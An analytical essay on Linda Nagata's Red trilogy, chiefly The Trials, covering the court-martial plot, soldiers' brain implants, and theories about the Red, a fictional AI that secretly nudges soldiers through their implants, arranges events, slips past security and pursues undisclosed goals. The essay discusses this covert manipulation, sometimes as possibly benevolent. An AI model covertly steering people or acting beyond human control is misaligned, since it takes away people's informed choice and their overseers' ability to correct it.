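# Linda Nagata's The Trials and the Red, the hidden AI that steers its soldiers

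## What does a reader need to know before The Trials?

*The Trials* (2015), a military science fiction novel by the American writer Linda Nagata, is the second book of a trilogy that begins with *The Red: First Light* (2013) and ends with *Going Dark* (2015). Its narrator, Lieutenant James Shelley of the US Army, faces a court-martial for a mission he and his squad carried out without authority. He has reason to doubt that the decision was wholly his own, because the Red, an artificial intelligence loose on the world's computer networks, has been reaching him through the equipment in his head.

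Nagata has lived most of her life in Hawaii and has programmed database-driven websites there, according to the author's note to her story *The Martian Obelisk*. She made her name in the 1990s with novels about nanotechnology. The first of them, *The Bohr Maker*, won a Locus Award, according to the entry *Nagata, Linda* in the SF Encyclopedia. *The Red: First Light* was her first science fiction novel for adults in ten years.

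### The story world

Nagata called the first novel "day-after-tomorrow fiction" in *Mission Complete*, an interview with Andrew Liptak. In her fictional America, the country fights one low-level war after another, and the extremely wealthy control the government. Some of them are defence contractors, whose business would fail without a war. The trilogy's word for a member of this wealthy class is "dragon".

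At the start of Nagata's *The Red: First Light*, Shelley explains the economics of the war to a sergeant who has just joined his outpost in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. He imagines the big contractors in an online meeting, asking who would like to host the next war. Nobody volunteers, because no contractor wants to kill its own taxpayers. Somebody proposes the Sahel, which has good open ground, no jungle, and a local leader, Ahab Matugo, who can serve as a figurehead. They choose sides by coin toss. China backs Matugo and an Arab alliance backs the status quo. The Americans join later, after finishing their previous war in Bolivia, to keep the contractors' shareholders happy.

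This is satire, and Shelley delivers it partly to needle the new arrival, but he half believes it. The insurgents his squad kills are mostly teenagers, and he would not be surprised if a contractor were financing them to keep American soldiers busy. He has heard a rumour that army intelligence uncovered a similar scheme in Bolivia and that somebody shelved the investigation to protect corporate reputations.

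The same lecture explains why the outpost has human soldiers. A combat robot costs ten million dollars, while a qualified, high-IQ soldier costs two hundred and fifty thousand. Even a dog bred and trained to wear army sensors costs twice as much as a soldier, so the squad keeps five strays. James Nicoll (2015), in *Someone to watch over us*, found the cost comparison with robots hard to believe, and it does look like a convenience for a novelist who needs infantry. But the rest of the technology follows from it. If people are the cheap component, the army has good reason to get more out of each one by wiring them up. Nicoll also admired the way Nagata handles the loss of civil liberties in this America. They have eroded gradually, without a coup or sudden break, and the characters have stopped noticing.

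### James Shelley

Shelley is twenty-three when the trilogy begins. His first attempt at anti-war activism led to his arrest, and he joined the army under a plea bargain to avoid prison. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Red: First Light*, he turned out, to general surprise, to be good at fighting.

Shelley began as the hero of a short story, "Through Your Eyes", which *Asimov's* magazine published in its April/May 2013 issue. Bob Blough's *Asimov's — April/May 2013* describes him as a civilian who has spent almost two months trying out a prototype that his cousin, a cybernetics engineer, set up for him. It consists of display screens worn in the eyes, sound input and output in the ears, and an antenna tattooed in fine lines at the back of the jaw. He loves it and compares it to "God's vision", then gets caught up in a protest march. Nagata meant the story to stand alone, but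 she told Liptak that she kept wondering what happened to Shelley afterwards, and that she realised from a background detail in the story that he would end up in the army. On her blog, Nagata (2013) added that she made the novel by combining this world with an idea she had first used in another story, "Nightside on Callisto".

Shelley wore a recording device in his eyes for pleasure before he was a soldier, but in the novels the army takes the recordings. The blogger Allie (2017), reviewing *The Red: First Light*, notes that a civilian in Shelley's world still has some right to privacy, while a soldier with a conviction has none. Shelley's superiors receive round-the-clock footage of his life, including his time with a sort-of-ex-girlfriend and with a friend who is still an activist.

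### How the army wires its soldiers

Shelley commands a linked combat squad (LCS), a small unit whose members share data with one another and with remote advisers. In theory it has nine soldiers, but he has never had more than six at his outpost, Fort Dassari. In the opening chapter of *The Trials*, Nagata explains how the link to the brain works.

Every LCS soldier has microbeads, tiny implants in the brain tissue. Some are chemical sensors that monitor the state of the brain, and others trigger the production of neurochemicals. The beads do nothing useful by themselves, so the soldier also wears a skullcap, a close-fitting cap like an athlete's with a mesh of fine wires embedded in it. The skullcap reads the sensors and switches the other beads on and off, which changes how the soldier feels.

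By the time of *The Trials*, Shelley has replaced the cap with a permanent version, the skullnet, a mesh of sensor threads implanted on the surface of his skull. Both devices contain a simple AI that monitors and stabilises brain activity. This AI is ordinary army equipment and has nothing to do with the Red. The skullnet's AI can also wake soldiers, as in the excerpt from Simon & Schuster's *Going Dark*, where Shelley mutters a command and his soldiers all wake at the same instant, with no grogginess.

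The skullnet also carries signals out of the brain. It learns the neural patterns that go with common words and orders, so Shelley can think "move out" and his soldiers hear a flat, synthetic copy of his voice say it. The early skullcap is cruder and works best with phrases he has practised.

The overlay is separate from all this. Shelley wears it in his eyes like contact lenses, and it displays data, runs software and records everything he sees. Audio buds implanted in his ears capture what he hears, and a gold line tattooed along his jaw is the antenna. One of its programs, FaceValue, analyses faces for emotion and deceit, and he uses it on his own squad. The overlay is unusual enough at Fort Dassari that the new sergeant asks him whether he is "cyborged".

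In a war zone the antenna may connect only to Guidance, the army's remote handlers. They work in offices in Frankfurt, Charleston and Sacramento, watching video from the soldiers' cameras and from the "angel", a small drone that flies above each patrol. The angel's software can recognise anyone who lives within twenty-five kilometres of the fort, even in poor light and from behind. Shelley's handler is code-named Delphi. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Nagata describes a handler as an adviser, a researcher and an extra pair of eyes who is "always peripheral to the decisions of the soldier", unlike a drone pilot, who controls the weapon directly.

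The soldiers also strap titanium exoskeletons over their uniforms. They call them "dead sisters" because the parts look like human bones. Struts run up the outside of the legs to the hips, and a frame across the back carries the weight of the pack. Microprocessors detect the wearer's movements and amplify them, so a soldier can leap four metres backwards out of danger. An exoskeleton can also move without a living wearer, and Shelley has seen one walk a dead man back from the fighting.

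A patrol in the first chapter of *The Red: First Light* shows the whole system in use. Shelley is crossing tall grass at night when he suddenly feels certain of danger. He pictures a red light, his skullcap picks up the image and puts it on every visor in the squad, and everybody freezes. When Delphi asks what he has, he thinks the words "a feeling", and the cap passes them on. The angel has found nothing, but Delphi brings it in closer and makes out the faint heat of a man in a camouflage suit with his arm cocked to throw. Shelley's targeting software plots the path of the grenade, and he shoots it in midair. Then a boy with an assault rifle breaks cover. Shelley lines up his weapon and feels the trigger drop away from his finger as the software takes over. A single round hits the boy between the eyes. The skullcap immediately begins to soothe Shelley. At dawn he tries to feel remorse about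 the three dead teenagers but cannot, because, he says, "Guidance makes sure of that."

Apart from the premonition, all of this is the army's own doing. Nagata's account of the handler as a peripheral adviser fits Delphi well enough, but it is hard to apply to a rifle that controls when it fires or a cap that removes guilt. Shelley knows this. In passages that Far Beyond Reality's *The Red by Linda Nagata* (2015) quotes, he says the army handbook calls the stimulation non-addictive and needs revising. He also calls himself an "emo-junkie" and imagines his real self screaming in a lightless room while the skullnet keeps him calm. The army has fitted its soldiers with a device that reads and alters the brain, then connected it to a network. Nagata told Liptak that cutting-edge developments have "unanticipated vulnerabilities".

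### What happens in The Red: First Light

Shelley has had premonitions like the one on that patrol before. No soldier has died under his command in nine months, in large part because of these hunches. Delphi dislikes them because she cannot explain them, but she no longer argues, having been on the line for two earlier ambushes that he sensed in advance. Specialist Matthew Ransom, a devout and cheerful killer, calls Shelley "King David" and believes the hunches come from God whispering in the lieutenant's ear.

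Shelley's luck runs out when he loses both legs in an attack on the squad. Lightspeed's *Book Reviews* (2016) notes that he seemed to know this attack was coming too. The army offers him a place in an experimental programme, where he receives robotic legs and, according to a reader's review on Goodreads, the permanent implant that replaces the cap. The legs are a prototype meant to make him a better fighter. Allie found Nagata's treatment of them convincing because Shelley has to learn to live with them, and nobody would give up a healthy limb to get them.

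While Shelley recovers, he learns that somebody has been cutting his recordings and those of his soldiers into a reality show called *Linked Combat Squad*. The first section of the novel is headed "Linked Combat Squad, Episode 1: Dark Patrol", so the reader has been following the show from the start. The show's popularity matters a great deal to *The Trials*, because it makes Shelley and his soldiers famous, and most of the country is on their side before any court hears the case.

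The army also investigates the hunches and concludes, in Nicoll's summary, that someone or something has subverted Shelley's implants and is using them to send him messages he does not consciously perceive. Thelma Sheridan, a defence contractor and one of the dragons, makes a similar but broader claim when Shelley meets her on orders a little before the midpoint of the book. In a speech that a reviewer at mondyboy quotes, she tells him that he is being used. She says that a force is interfering in human affairs, and that "we built its house, when we built the Cloud". The force is the Red, and the Cloud is the trilogy's name for the networked data centres that store and process the world's information.

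Sheridan decides to kill the Red by destroying the network it runs on. On what Americans come to call Coma Day, seven improvised nuclear devices wreck data exchanges across the United States, shatter the Cloud and bring down the economy. Nicoll thought the method needlessly dramatic and likely to attract the sort of congressional investigation a contractor would want to avoid. The attack also fails to kill the Red, which is still running, out of sight, on what Shelley estimates are a million servers.

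Reviewers disagree widely about how many people Coma Day killed, and Nagata gives no figure in the opening chapter of *The Trials*. She shows its effects through individual lives. One soldier whom Shelley later commands lost his parents and sisters in Seattle and enlisted as soon as the recruiting office reopened. Another belonged to a unit in the Sahel that went nine days without supplies or reinforcements, ran out of ammunition and was defeated. In *The Trials*, travel and communication are still difficult months later. Reactor's *Apocalypse Squad* (2015) notes that office buildings and car parks stand empty in the background of the novel while the rich build themselves private space stations.

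People high in the government and the chain of command shelter Sheridan from prosecution, so Colonel Steven Kendrick, Shelley's commander by this point, decides to act without them. He has handpicked his squad for certain personality traits, including a strong sense of justice and a loyalty to the group that will survive pressure. With backing from a private firm, Kendrick leads the squad on an operation code-named First Light. They seize Sheridan and fly her to Niamey, the capital of Niger, to stand trial for crimes against humanity (Sharon Browning, *The Trials by Linda Nagata*).

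Kendrick dies before the squad comes home, and Shelley suffers heavy personal losses. Seven soldiers survive, and the media name them the Apocalypse Squad. They include only two of the five who walked out of the gate at Fort Dassari in the first chapter: Shelley and Jaynie Vasquez, the sergeant he lectured. The seven could have stayed abroad, but they choose to fly back to Washington and let the army arrest them, because a court-martial would put on the public record why they had acted and who had protected Sheridan.

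## What happens in The Trials, and are Shelley's choices his own?

*The Trials* opens five months after the Apocalypse Squad flew home and let the army arrest them. Shelley has used his popularity to get ten minutes with the other six in a bare conference room at the federal courthouse in Washington. Their lawyers aren't present, but there are cameras in the corners. He tells them that the lawyers want them to "crucify Colonel Kendrick".

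### The court-martial

In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks reprints, Shelley lists the charges: conspiracy, multiple counts of murder, aggravated assault, robbery of more than $500, kidnapping, and a general charge of harming the good order and discipline of the armed forces. He himself faces another charge, destruction of military property, because he was present when Kendrick wrecked an army helicopter. A conviction could mean life in prison or execution. Lightspeed's reviewer says the charge is treason, which is not on Shelley's list.

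Nobody disputes that the squad did everything the army accuses them of, and several devices, including Shelley's overlay, recorded every moment. The remaining question is whether circumstances justified the mission. The court is desperate to avoid it because any serious answer would lead to the people who sheltered Thelma Sheridan, perhaps as far up as the president. Prosecution and defence are both under pressure to keep the case narrow.

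The attorneys have therefore proposed a defence of lack of mental responsibility. Shelley would testify that Kendrick, who is dead and cannot object, controlled his thoughts, emotions and decisions through the skullnet. The others would say that Kendrick hacked their heads through their skullcaps and they did not understand what they were doing. The soldiers could expect a not-guilty verdict and a medical discharge. Shelley has already decided to refuse, but he tells the other six that they can still take the offer and blame their commanding officers, himself included. They would all have to agree, because a single dissenter would cast doubt on the rest. He offers to step outside while they talk.

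Sergeant Jaynie Vasquez tells him to skip the drama and dissents immediately, and the others follow her. They refuse partly out of loyalty to Kendrick, whose memory they will not insult, and partly because they understand what the plea would do to the case. If seven soldiers had no idea what they were doing, the court would not need to ask why they did it. The blame would fall on a dead colonel and some misused equipment, and the corruption they came home to expose would stay hidden.

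Shelley's own plan relies on court procedure. Because this is a death-penalty case, the court must enter a plea of not guilty, and the prosecution must then prove its case step by step on the public record. Shelley intends to answer with the soldiers' oath to defend the Constitution against enemies "foreign and domestic", and to push the judge at every stage to examine who protected Sheridan. He concedes that a competent attorney would call this an amateur's optimism. Jaynie supports him, but she asks whether he means to burn everything down and warns that he might not like what follows.

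Nagata told Liptak that the prospect of writing a court-martial intimidated her. Her two main sources were the US government's *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which gave her the process and the details of the charges, and the transcripts of Chelsea Manning's trial, which showed her how people speak in a military court. Manning, an army intelligence analyst who had leaked classified documents to WikiLeaks, was on trial while Nagata wrote the opening of the novel. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit group, used donations to pay for a stenographer and put the transcripts online. Manning's case was very different from the one Nagata had in mind, but she found it extremely helpful as a model of procedure and dialect. Her attention to dialect shows, for example, when Shelley's uncle Brandon, a civilian lawyer helping the defence for free, says "prosecutor", swears, and corrects himself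 to the army's term, "trial counsel".

### The hidden link

Brandon makes that slip a few minutes after the meeting, when he storms into the consultation room where Shelley is waiting. Trial counsel has complained that Shelley turned his soldiers against their best interests. Brandon thinks she has a point, because Shelley was supposed to present the offer fairly but began by calling it a crucifixion.

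Brandon hands Shelley a tablet, and Shelley objects that its network connection is off. Brandon says that's deliberate, because Shelley isn't allowed an outside link. Shelley answers that Guidance still links to his overlay at least once a day to upload whatever he has seen and heard. Brandon didn't know this. He understood that Shelley was to have no connection at all, because Guidance is worried about a hack. Both men realize that the Red could reach Shelley, since it can eventually reach anything linked to the Cloud and somebody is linking him to it every day.

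Brandon wants to report it. Shelley begs him not to, because Guidance would remove the skullnet and the overlay. Once he is alone, Shelley thinks of a worse outcome. Trial counsel could argue that an intruder in his head makes him mentally incompetent, extend the diagnosis to his squad, cancel the trial and confine all seven of them to a psychiatric ward.

Shelley's positions in the two conversations are hard to reconcile. He has just refused to say that Kendrick controlled him through his skullnet, which would have been a lie. But something did get into his head. The lawyers' defence would be closer to the truth if it named the Red instead of Kendrick, and Shelley is now hiding evidence that might support that version. He has a principled reason, since that version would also stop the trial he wants, but he also cannot face losing the equipment. He flatly denies Brandon's suggestion that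 he might be better off without it.

As soon as Shelley mentions the uploads, he asks himself why he did. He blames this habit of questioning his motives on having been "infested with the Red", though he says the Red has not been active in his head for months. Oddly, he suspects only the impulse to tell his uncle and does not ask where the impulse to keep the secret came from, even though secrecy keeps the way into his head open. He assures himself that the uploads are an automated process, which may well be true, but he offers no evidence.

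### Hunches, and the voice of God

While the Red was active, its signal reached Shelley through his network link and the equipment on his head. He felt it as a hunch, not as a voice giving him orders, and Browning describes it as a kind of sixth sense for danger. In Publishers Weekly's account of the first novel, the hunches brought victory or at least kept losses down, though Shelley still lost his legs.

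Feeling certain about a hunch doesn't reveal where it came from. Ransom attributed Shelley's hunches to God and nicknamed him "King David", after the biblical king whom God favoured. Shelley looked for a more worldly cause and concluded that it was an intelligence on the network. By *The Trials* Ransom is dead, and the media call Shelley both "King David" and "the Lion of Black Cross". He earned the second title in the hours after the Coma Day explosions, when his squad fought its way through an underground Cold War facility called Black Cross to get the codes that would disarm more nuclear devices hidden in American cities.

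Liptak asked Nagata about the religious language, and whether people would come to treat AI systems as a sort of deity. "Some might. Who knows?" she replied. She wanted the book to reflect religion's place in American life. Shelley had an agnostic upbringing and little interest in belief, but the army puts him among people who take it seriously, and he keeps running into questions of duty and fate. Nagata said that "in his own cynical way, he's looking for answers." By the time of the court-martial, he has lost some of that cynicism. Shelley himself talks of crucifixion, and when Brandon challenges him, he says it is a metaphor. Brandon says he preferred the cynical kid to this "true-believer shit".

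The Red can also influence people without touching their brains. Browning notes that it creates or manipulates events, often small and personal ones, to bring about particular outcomes, and that the effects sometimes spread around the world. Shelley refers to this when he says the Red "rewrote the plotline of my life". Nicoll compares him to an important chess piece among others on the Red's board.

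This makes it hard for Shelley to know where the influence stops. On the tablet he finds news footage of tens of thousands of people demonstrating for his release a block away, many in elaborate masks so that their employers will not recognise them. A new episode of *Linked Combat Squad* came out two nights earlier, and he wonders whether something in it persuaded them to come. He does not know who edits the show or where his recordings go. Nothing in the scene ties the episode to the Red, but after the events of the first novel Shelley can hardly rule out its involvement.

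### What the public thinks a linked soldier is

The mental-responsibility defence might well have succeeded, because it fits what people already believe. Shelley says people outside the linked combat squads commonly see the squads' soldiers as soulless killing machines controlled by their handlers. Reactor's reviewer thought the contrast between this image and Shelley's very human trauma was one of the strongest things in the novels.

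In the consultation-room scene, for example, one of the videos on the tablet is the new episode, which the filmmaker has cut from recordings of the First Light mission. Reading the title makes Shelley's hands shake, and he puts the tablet down before he drops it. An icon lights up at the edge of his vision to show that the skullnet is adjusting his brain chemistry, and he paces the room while he waits for it to work. He does not want to see Ransom shot in the head again or watch Kendrick's slow death. Above all, he does not want to hear Lissa, his girlfriend in the first novel, whom he already hears in his dreams. A mercenary hired by Carl Vanda kidnapped her to gain leverage over Shelley during the flight, and she burned to death above the Atlantic.

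Then he plays the episode anyway. When Brandon returns much later, Shelley is still bent over the screen, and in his mind he is back on the plane. His uncle has to switch the tablet off by voice command.

A stranger who saw only the calm that follows might take Shelley for an automaton, which is how many people imagine soldiers like him. Trial counsel relies on the same idea when she asks the judge, Colonel Monteiro, to ban skullcaps from the courtroom, arguing that they interfere with "individual self-determination". Shelley at first hopes she is joking. He says that the caps don't work that way and that a ban would endanger his soldiers' mental health. His own skullnet has no off switch, so he could comply only by having surgery. He adds that the army used to collect soldiers' caps before they went on leave but no longer does.

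He is probably right that a traumatised soldier will testify better with the cap than without it. But his equipment also kept him from feeling remorse for three dead teenagers at Fort Dassari. Both sides in the courtroom assume there is a real soldier whom the cap either suppresses or supports. After years of use, it is not obvious that anyone could separate the soldier from the cap, and the army's change of policy on leave suggests it has given up trying.

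### The pardon and the hunt for the bombs

Monteiro is under orders to finish quickly. She refuses to try Shelley separately from his soldiers, and the lawyers tentatively agree to begin on Monday, three days after the squad's meeting. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Trials*, the president pardons all seven after the court-martial because public opinion is overwhelmingly on their side. The pardon frees them without settling whether they were right, the question Shelley had wanted a court to address.

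The army discharges them, and Shelley goes home to New York, where he meets Delphi, his former handler. The middle of the book begins quietly, as he tries to live as a civilian with what he has done and lost. Then assassins come after him, and this time he appears to have no warning from the Red. He also learns that other billionaires still hold nuclear devices and intend to use them.

The squad reunites to stop a second Coma Day. They work for the private firm that backed the First Light mission, and Publishers Weekly describes the firm as a vigilante organisation. Their search for the devices takes them across the United States and out over the Atlantic. By now the public has heard rumours of the Red, and Browning notes that as the rumours have spread, more people want to control it. This gives Shelley more reason to wonder who benefits from each mission. In a passage Browning quotes, a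 speaker tells Shelley that many people are like him: "They want a chance to be a hero." The speaker says the Red allows this within a "managed chaos" that stops short of destroying the world.

### The last mission

The last remaining warhead is in orbit, where the super-rich have private space stations. In the final part, Shelley goes after the warhead in a space plane.

Introducing the third book in *Reviews by Contributor*, Nicoll explains that the world believes Shelley died when somebody blew up the plane in mid-air. Shelley survived, but he lets everyone go on thinking he is dead, including his lover, Delphi, and his closest comrade, Jaynie. According to a synopsis of *Going Dark* at the bookseller Standaard Boekhandel, he has learned that other soldiers have also served the Red's purposes, and he has accepted his place among them. He would not tell a court that something had controlled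 him, yet he gives up his name and both relationships to work for the intelligence that hacked his head.

### Whose choices were they?

In *Fiction by Linda Nagata*, her guide to her own books, Nagata asks whether Shelley's choices are his own or whether the Red makes them for him. She also asks, with millions of lives at stake, "does the answer even matter?"

The hunches the Red gives Shelley don't seem to override his will, though Barnes & Noble's *The Red Trilogy Offers a Thrilling Hybrid of Military Action* calls him a puppet whom the Red forces to act against it. On the night patrol in the Sahel, Shelley felt sure of danger and signalled his squad to freeze. He already wanted to keep them alive, and he would have done the same if Delphi had warned him over the radio. Nobody would say that Delphi had made that decision for him. But he can ask Delphi what she has seen and decide whether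 to believe her, and he could not question the Red when he did not know it was there. On those patrols he lost the chance to judge the source of the warning, which is a serious loss, but a smaller one than the loss of his will.

The First Light mission is a harder case, because it went far beyond keeping his soldiers alive. Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* says the squad acted on orders from both their superior and the Red. But the values behind the mission seem to be Shelley's own. He was in trouble for protesting against war before the army put a cap on his head, so nobody had to implant a dislike of war profiteers. Someone who wanted Sheridan put on trial only had to place Shelley where a person with his values would go and capture her.

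Whether that makes the act less his depends on how we judge ordinary persuasion. Kendrick chose his soldiers for their sense of justice and their loyalty, then gave them a mission that appealed to both. Shelley does something similar in the conference room. He knows his squad's loyalties, he opens with the word "crucify", and he runs lie-detection software on their faces as they answer. Their refusal is still their own, because they understand the offer and the penalty and can give their reasons for turning the offer down. If careful selection and a loaded presentation cancelled responsibility, the lawyers' defence would be sound, but the squad calls it bullshit. Shelley cannot consistently hold his soldiers to that standard and excuse himself from it. The theory that the Red lets people be heroes does not excuse him either, because it implies that he already wanted to be one.

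This assumes that the values are Shelley's own, which the skullnet makes hard to establish. It changes how he feels many times a day, and an intruder has had access to it. An intelligence that can give him a hunch might also be able to give him a conviction, so finding that an act matches his deepest beliefs would not show that he chose it freely. The siderite.dev post *The Trials (The Red #2) and Going Dark (The Red #3)* makes roughly this complaint. It compares the story to Stockholm syndrome, the attachment that some hostages form to their captors, because other people repeatedly coerce Shelley into missions that look worthless to him at first, and he later talks himself into seeing them as his duty. His later approval is weak evidence that he acted freely, because the skullnet is constantly adjusting his brain.

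Shelley's months in jail don't settle whether his choices are his own. The Red seemed to be gone from his head, and he still turned down the plea and wanted the trial, which suggests that he held his convictions without its help. But he also mentions a daily upload, so he can't be sure the Red was absent. Surgery would allow a better test, but he won't consider it.

Whether Shelley's choices are his own makes little difference while a warhead is missing, because somebody has to find it even if the prompting to look is suspicious. Browning reads Shelley this way, as a patriot who sets aside the question of who is controlling him when a new nuclear threat appears. The question matters more when Shelley has to decide what he owes to the people who died on the First Light mission, or whether to keep the equipment through which the Red first reached him.

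## What kind of AI is the Red, and what does it want?

By the end of *The Trials*, Shelley is serving an intelligence that nobody in the trilogy can describe with much confidence. The Red appeared in print a year before he did, in Nagata's short story *Nightside on Callisto* (2012), which she sold to the magazine Lightspeed. The story follows four elderly women on a moon of Jupiter in the far future.

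### The short story

Jayne, who is about a hundred, has spent most of her life defending the Shell Cities, a union of orbital habitats determined to keep the Red out. On Earth, the Red steers the thoughts and actions of billions of people toward goals that Jayne considers unknowable. She can't say whether it is alive or aware, and she has no opinion on whether it is good. She feels safe on Callisto because signals from Earth take too long to reach it for the Red to operate there.

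Then the station's construction robots stop accepting commands and blow a hole in the roof, killing one of the women. The team's engineer discovers that a foil-thin wafer in the landing pod sent the robots new instructions and changed their access codes. The robots can learn, though they are not self-aware. After two of the women hunt them as a pair, the robots begin to attack in pairs, and after Jayne hits one with a plastic rod, others turn up carrying steel bars. The survivors eventually trap them, switch them off and reset them.

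Jayne's old comrade Berit is certain that the Red sabotaged the mission because it doesn't want the Shell Cities to grow. She may be right, but nobody finds out who put the wafer in the pod. The women see an effect, attribute it to the Red and then assign it a motive, much as people in the novels do.

In an interview with Lightspeed that year, Nagata said the Red "was born in the writing of this story" as an extension of some current trends, which she did not name. She suspected at once that it was the seed of a novel. She also called leaving it unexplained a personal triumph, because novelists like to explain things. The novels explain a little more and bring the Red much closer. It saves Shelley's life several times, whereas Jayne has fought it from a distance all her life.

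### Where it runs and where it came from

The most certain fact about the Red is that it runs across the Cloud, spread too widely for Coma Day to have destroyed it. Given time, it can get into almost anything connected to the Cloud, but in *Going Dark* a laboratory with tight enough security keeps it out.

The Red's origin is uncertain. In a passage of *The Trials* quoted by Open Letters Monthly, Shelley reports speculation that it began as a marketing AI, perhaps one equipped with a secret all-access pass developed by an American defence contractor. Nagata returned to the question in "National Security Council", a short vignette she wrote for a strategy paper on future risks and how government might change. The paper was never published, and a couple of years later she posted the piece on her blog as *A Vignette From the Story World of The Red* (2019). In the vignette, the two parts of Shelley's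 account become alternatives, and the Red might have started either as a covert marketing program or as a contractor's hacking program that searched security systems for hidden back doors.

The contractor theory would explain how the Red gets into secure places. It would also mean that Thelma Sheridan, a defence contractor herself, set off nuclear devices to destroy something her own industry had made. A marketing program would have had reason to learn what individual people want and how to influence them, which is useful for an AI that works by nudging soldiers and arranging small events. The combined theory would explain both the Red's access and its skill at influencing people, but no character produces any code or names a company. Andrew Liptak, who reviewed all three novels for Lightspeed, still thought the Red might be a marketing program out of control or something else.

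### Goals without self-awareness

The vignette takes place at an emergency meeting in the White House. The engineer who built the Coma Day bombs has been murdered in a secret interrogation room. The killer, a known dissident who should never have been able to get in, is also dead. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, suspects that the Red let the killer in. When the president's ethics adviser agrees, the president asks her whether she too is recommending a belief in "self-aware cyber ghosts".

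The adviser replies that the Red need not be self-aware, and that most theories discount the possibility. Complex algorithms that adapt to circumstances could account for everything people attribute to it. The Chairman says it has "intentionality whether self-aware or not", meaning that its actions have a purpose even if it isn't conscious. The robots on Callisto are a smaller example. They pick up tactics from their enemies and pursue the women across the roof. Their behaviour unsettles Jayne because it looks like will, though she knows it isn't.

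Nothing in Shelley's experience contradicts the adviser, since a hunch can't tell him whether its source has any experience of its own.

### The plot of Going Dark

Simon & Schuster's excerpt from *Going Dark* begins eighteen months after Shelley fell back to Earth. He is now a captain in Existential Threat Management (ETM) Strike Squad 7-1, whose soldiers are all officially dead. The Red picks their missions. Major William Kanoa, who pulled Shelley out of the Pacific and recruited him, is their remote handler. Two civilian analysts support them with surveillance from the Red. The squad lives at a mothballed army training centre in Texas and travels on forged orders, which get it to the Arctic aboard a US Navy submarine.

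The target is Deep Winter Sigil, an oil-drilling platform with a heavily guarded laboratory. The soldiers call this a look-and-see mission because they won't know whether the raid is justified until they are inside. The last two such missions uncovered drug labs. On the submarine, a new recruit, Alex Tran, jokes that with the Red on their side they are superheroes. Shelley rebukes him in front of everyone, saying that the Red is neither infallible nor all-knowing and may not share their interests. He asks, "If the Red could control the situation, why send us in at all?"

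The raid goes badly from the start. The Red and the analysts have both missed a helicopter parked on the platform. Vincent Glover, who commands the mercenaries guarding it, shoots eleven of the staff and takes off with the chief scientist, Toni Parris, and a case of microbes. As the helicopter starts up, Shelley's skullnet icon lights and he becomes certain that he must stop it. He stands up on an exposed block of ice during a firefight and shoots. The squad calls this state "operating". When the confidence fades, his hands are shaking, and he concludes that the Red put the shot ahead of his safety.

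The squad chases Glover across the ice, kills him and rescues Parris. There was never a weapon, and she tells Shelley that the microbes may lead to a treatment for degenerative brain diseases and that she was working in the Arctic to get around the permit rules. The pilot who should collect the squad is stuck at a refuelling stop, where an official doubts his forged papers, a problem the Red would normally handle. Shelley steals a helicopter from a nearby research station. A Chinese fighter destroys it seconds after his soldiers jump out, and Canadian jets chase the fighter away. On the flight home he learns that China, Canada, Denmark and Russia have sent up warplanes and that an air war has begun.

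According to Nicoll's *A Thief in the Night* (2016), a disgruntled member later exposes the squad, and the United States forcibly brings it back under formal control. Its new commanders show Shelley evidence of a campaign of murder and sabotage that would hand power to a tiny minority. Liptak adds that the squad goes on increasingly dangerous missions in the Middle East and discovers that people want to control the Red to rule the world. Shelley's missions also take him back into orbit and into conflict with Delphi and Jaynie. In Liptak's reading, Shelley is almost, but not quite, ready to die for his beliefs at the end.

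### One AI or several?

Even before the raid, Shelley has begun to suspect that the Red is not a single entity and that its aspects are uncoordinated, but he keeps this from his soldiers. Publishers Weekly's review of *Going Dark* gives two possible explanations for the bad missions: the Red is acting erratically, or other AIs with different aims have evolved. Nicoll hints at a rival AI when he asks whether "some thing" rather than someone is behind the sabotage. Liptak describes the Red as an intelligence that is not necessarily an individual and whose parts may work against each other. He says people can fool it, manipulate it and ultimately control it.

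If a separate AI is causing the damage, the soldiers can fight it and keep taking orders from the Red. If the conflict is inside the Red, or if somebody has learned to manipulate it, they can no longer follow an order just because it came from the Red, since they can't tell which part of it, or whose interest, the order serves.

The Arctic raid by itself doesn't prove any of this. When Shelley asks why his squad hasn't been erased from a satellite image, as it usually is, Kanoa guesses that the Red's resources may be busy elsewhere. Later Kanoa says that the Chinese attack forced the Red to "revisit this mission", after which the pilot's papers suddenly pass inspection. A single AI with too much to do would behave like this. The sabotage campaign is better evidence of a second will, though it might equally be a human one.

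### What does it want?

The most popular theory, which gives Shelley's squad its name, is that the Red exists to stop humanity from destroying itself. Publishers Weekly describes its purpose more narrowly, saying the Red is apparently dedicated to avoiding nuclear war. Much of the plot fits these descriptions. Shelley spends most of *The Trials* hunting stray nuclear devices, and in *Going Dark* his orders are to stop anyone who tries to "brew up an apocalypse".

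But seven devices exploded on Coma Day. On the same day, artillery fire on the Korean Peninsula grew into a short war that, in Kanoa's opinion, came within minutes of going nuclear. The Red may have tried to prevent all this and failed, which would fit what Shelley tells Tran about its limits. The Arctic raid is harder to reconcile with the theory, because there the Red's own mission sets the air forces of China and Russia, both nuclear powers, against their neighbours. Still, an AI could sincerely pursue peace and blunder into a war. The theory can therefore still be right about the Red's intentions, but it doesn't guarantee that the Red's orders will make anyone safer.

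Another explanation for the disasters is managed chaos, the theory that the Red permits any conflict short of the world's destruction. The speaker Browning quotes says that instability creates openings for social experiments and real-life adventure games. Browning adds that, on this view, the Red has no final goal and exploits possibilities even when they conflict. This would explain why an AI with access to almost everything has not stopped the small wars that open the trilogy. It also fits the marketing theory, since a program built to give customers what they want might give people who want to be heroes something heroic to do.

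Almost any event can be taken to confirm the theory of managed chaos, since the Red could be either stopping a war or allowing it to continue. Only the end of the world would count against the theory. In the Arctic, at least, the Red doesn't look like a careful moderator. It seems to lose track of the mission, and it warns the squad only when a Chinese fighter is already closing in.

Other events suggest that the Red has several goals. Arctic drilling projects suffer constant equipment failures, missing deliveries and software faults. Yet when an undersea well blew out, crews and equipment arrived without delay and sealed it within seventy-two hours. Shelley takes this as strong evidence that the Red wants to preserve the Arctic and discourage development there. This goal could fit the first theory, since a damaged climate might count as a threat to humanity's survival, but it has little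 to do with nuclear war.

The murder in the vignette is harder to explain. The president's advisers consider whether the Red wanted to silence the engineer, but interrogators had already extracted everything he knew. Revenge seems unlikely to serve any public purpose, since the government will keep his detention and death secret. Perhaps the Red meant to warn the government, give it a chance to repair its security, or, as the ethicist cautiously suggests, make it reconsider what it does in secret. The president concludes that the Red might have multiple goals "and we may never know what any of them are". This is the safest reading of the evidence, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the Red will do next.

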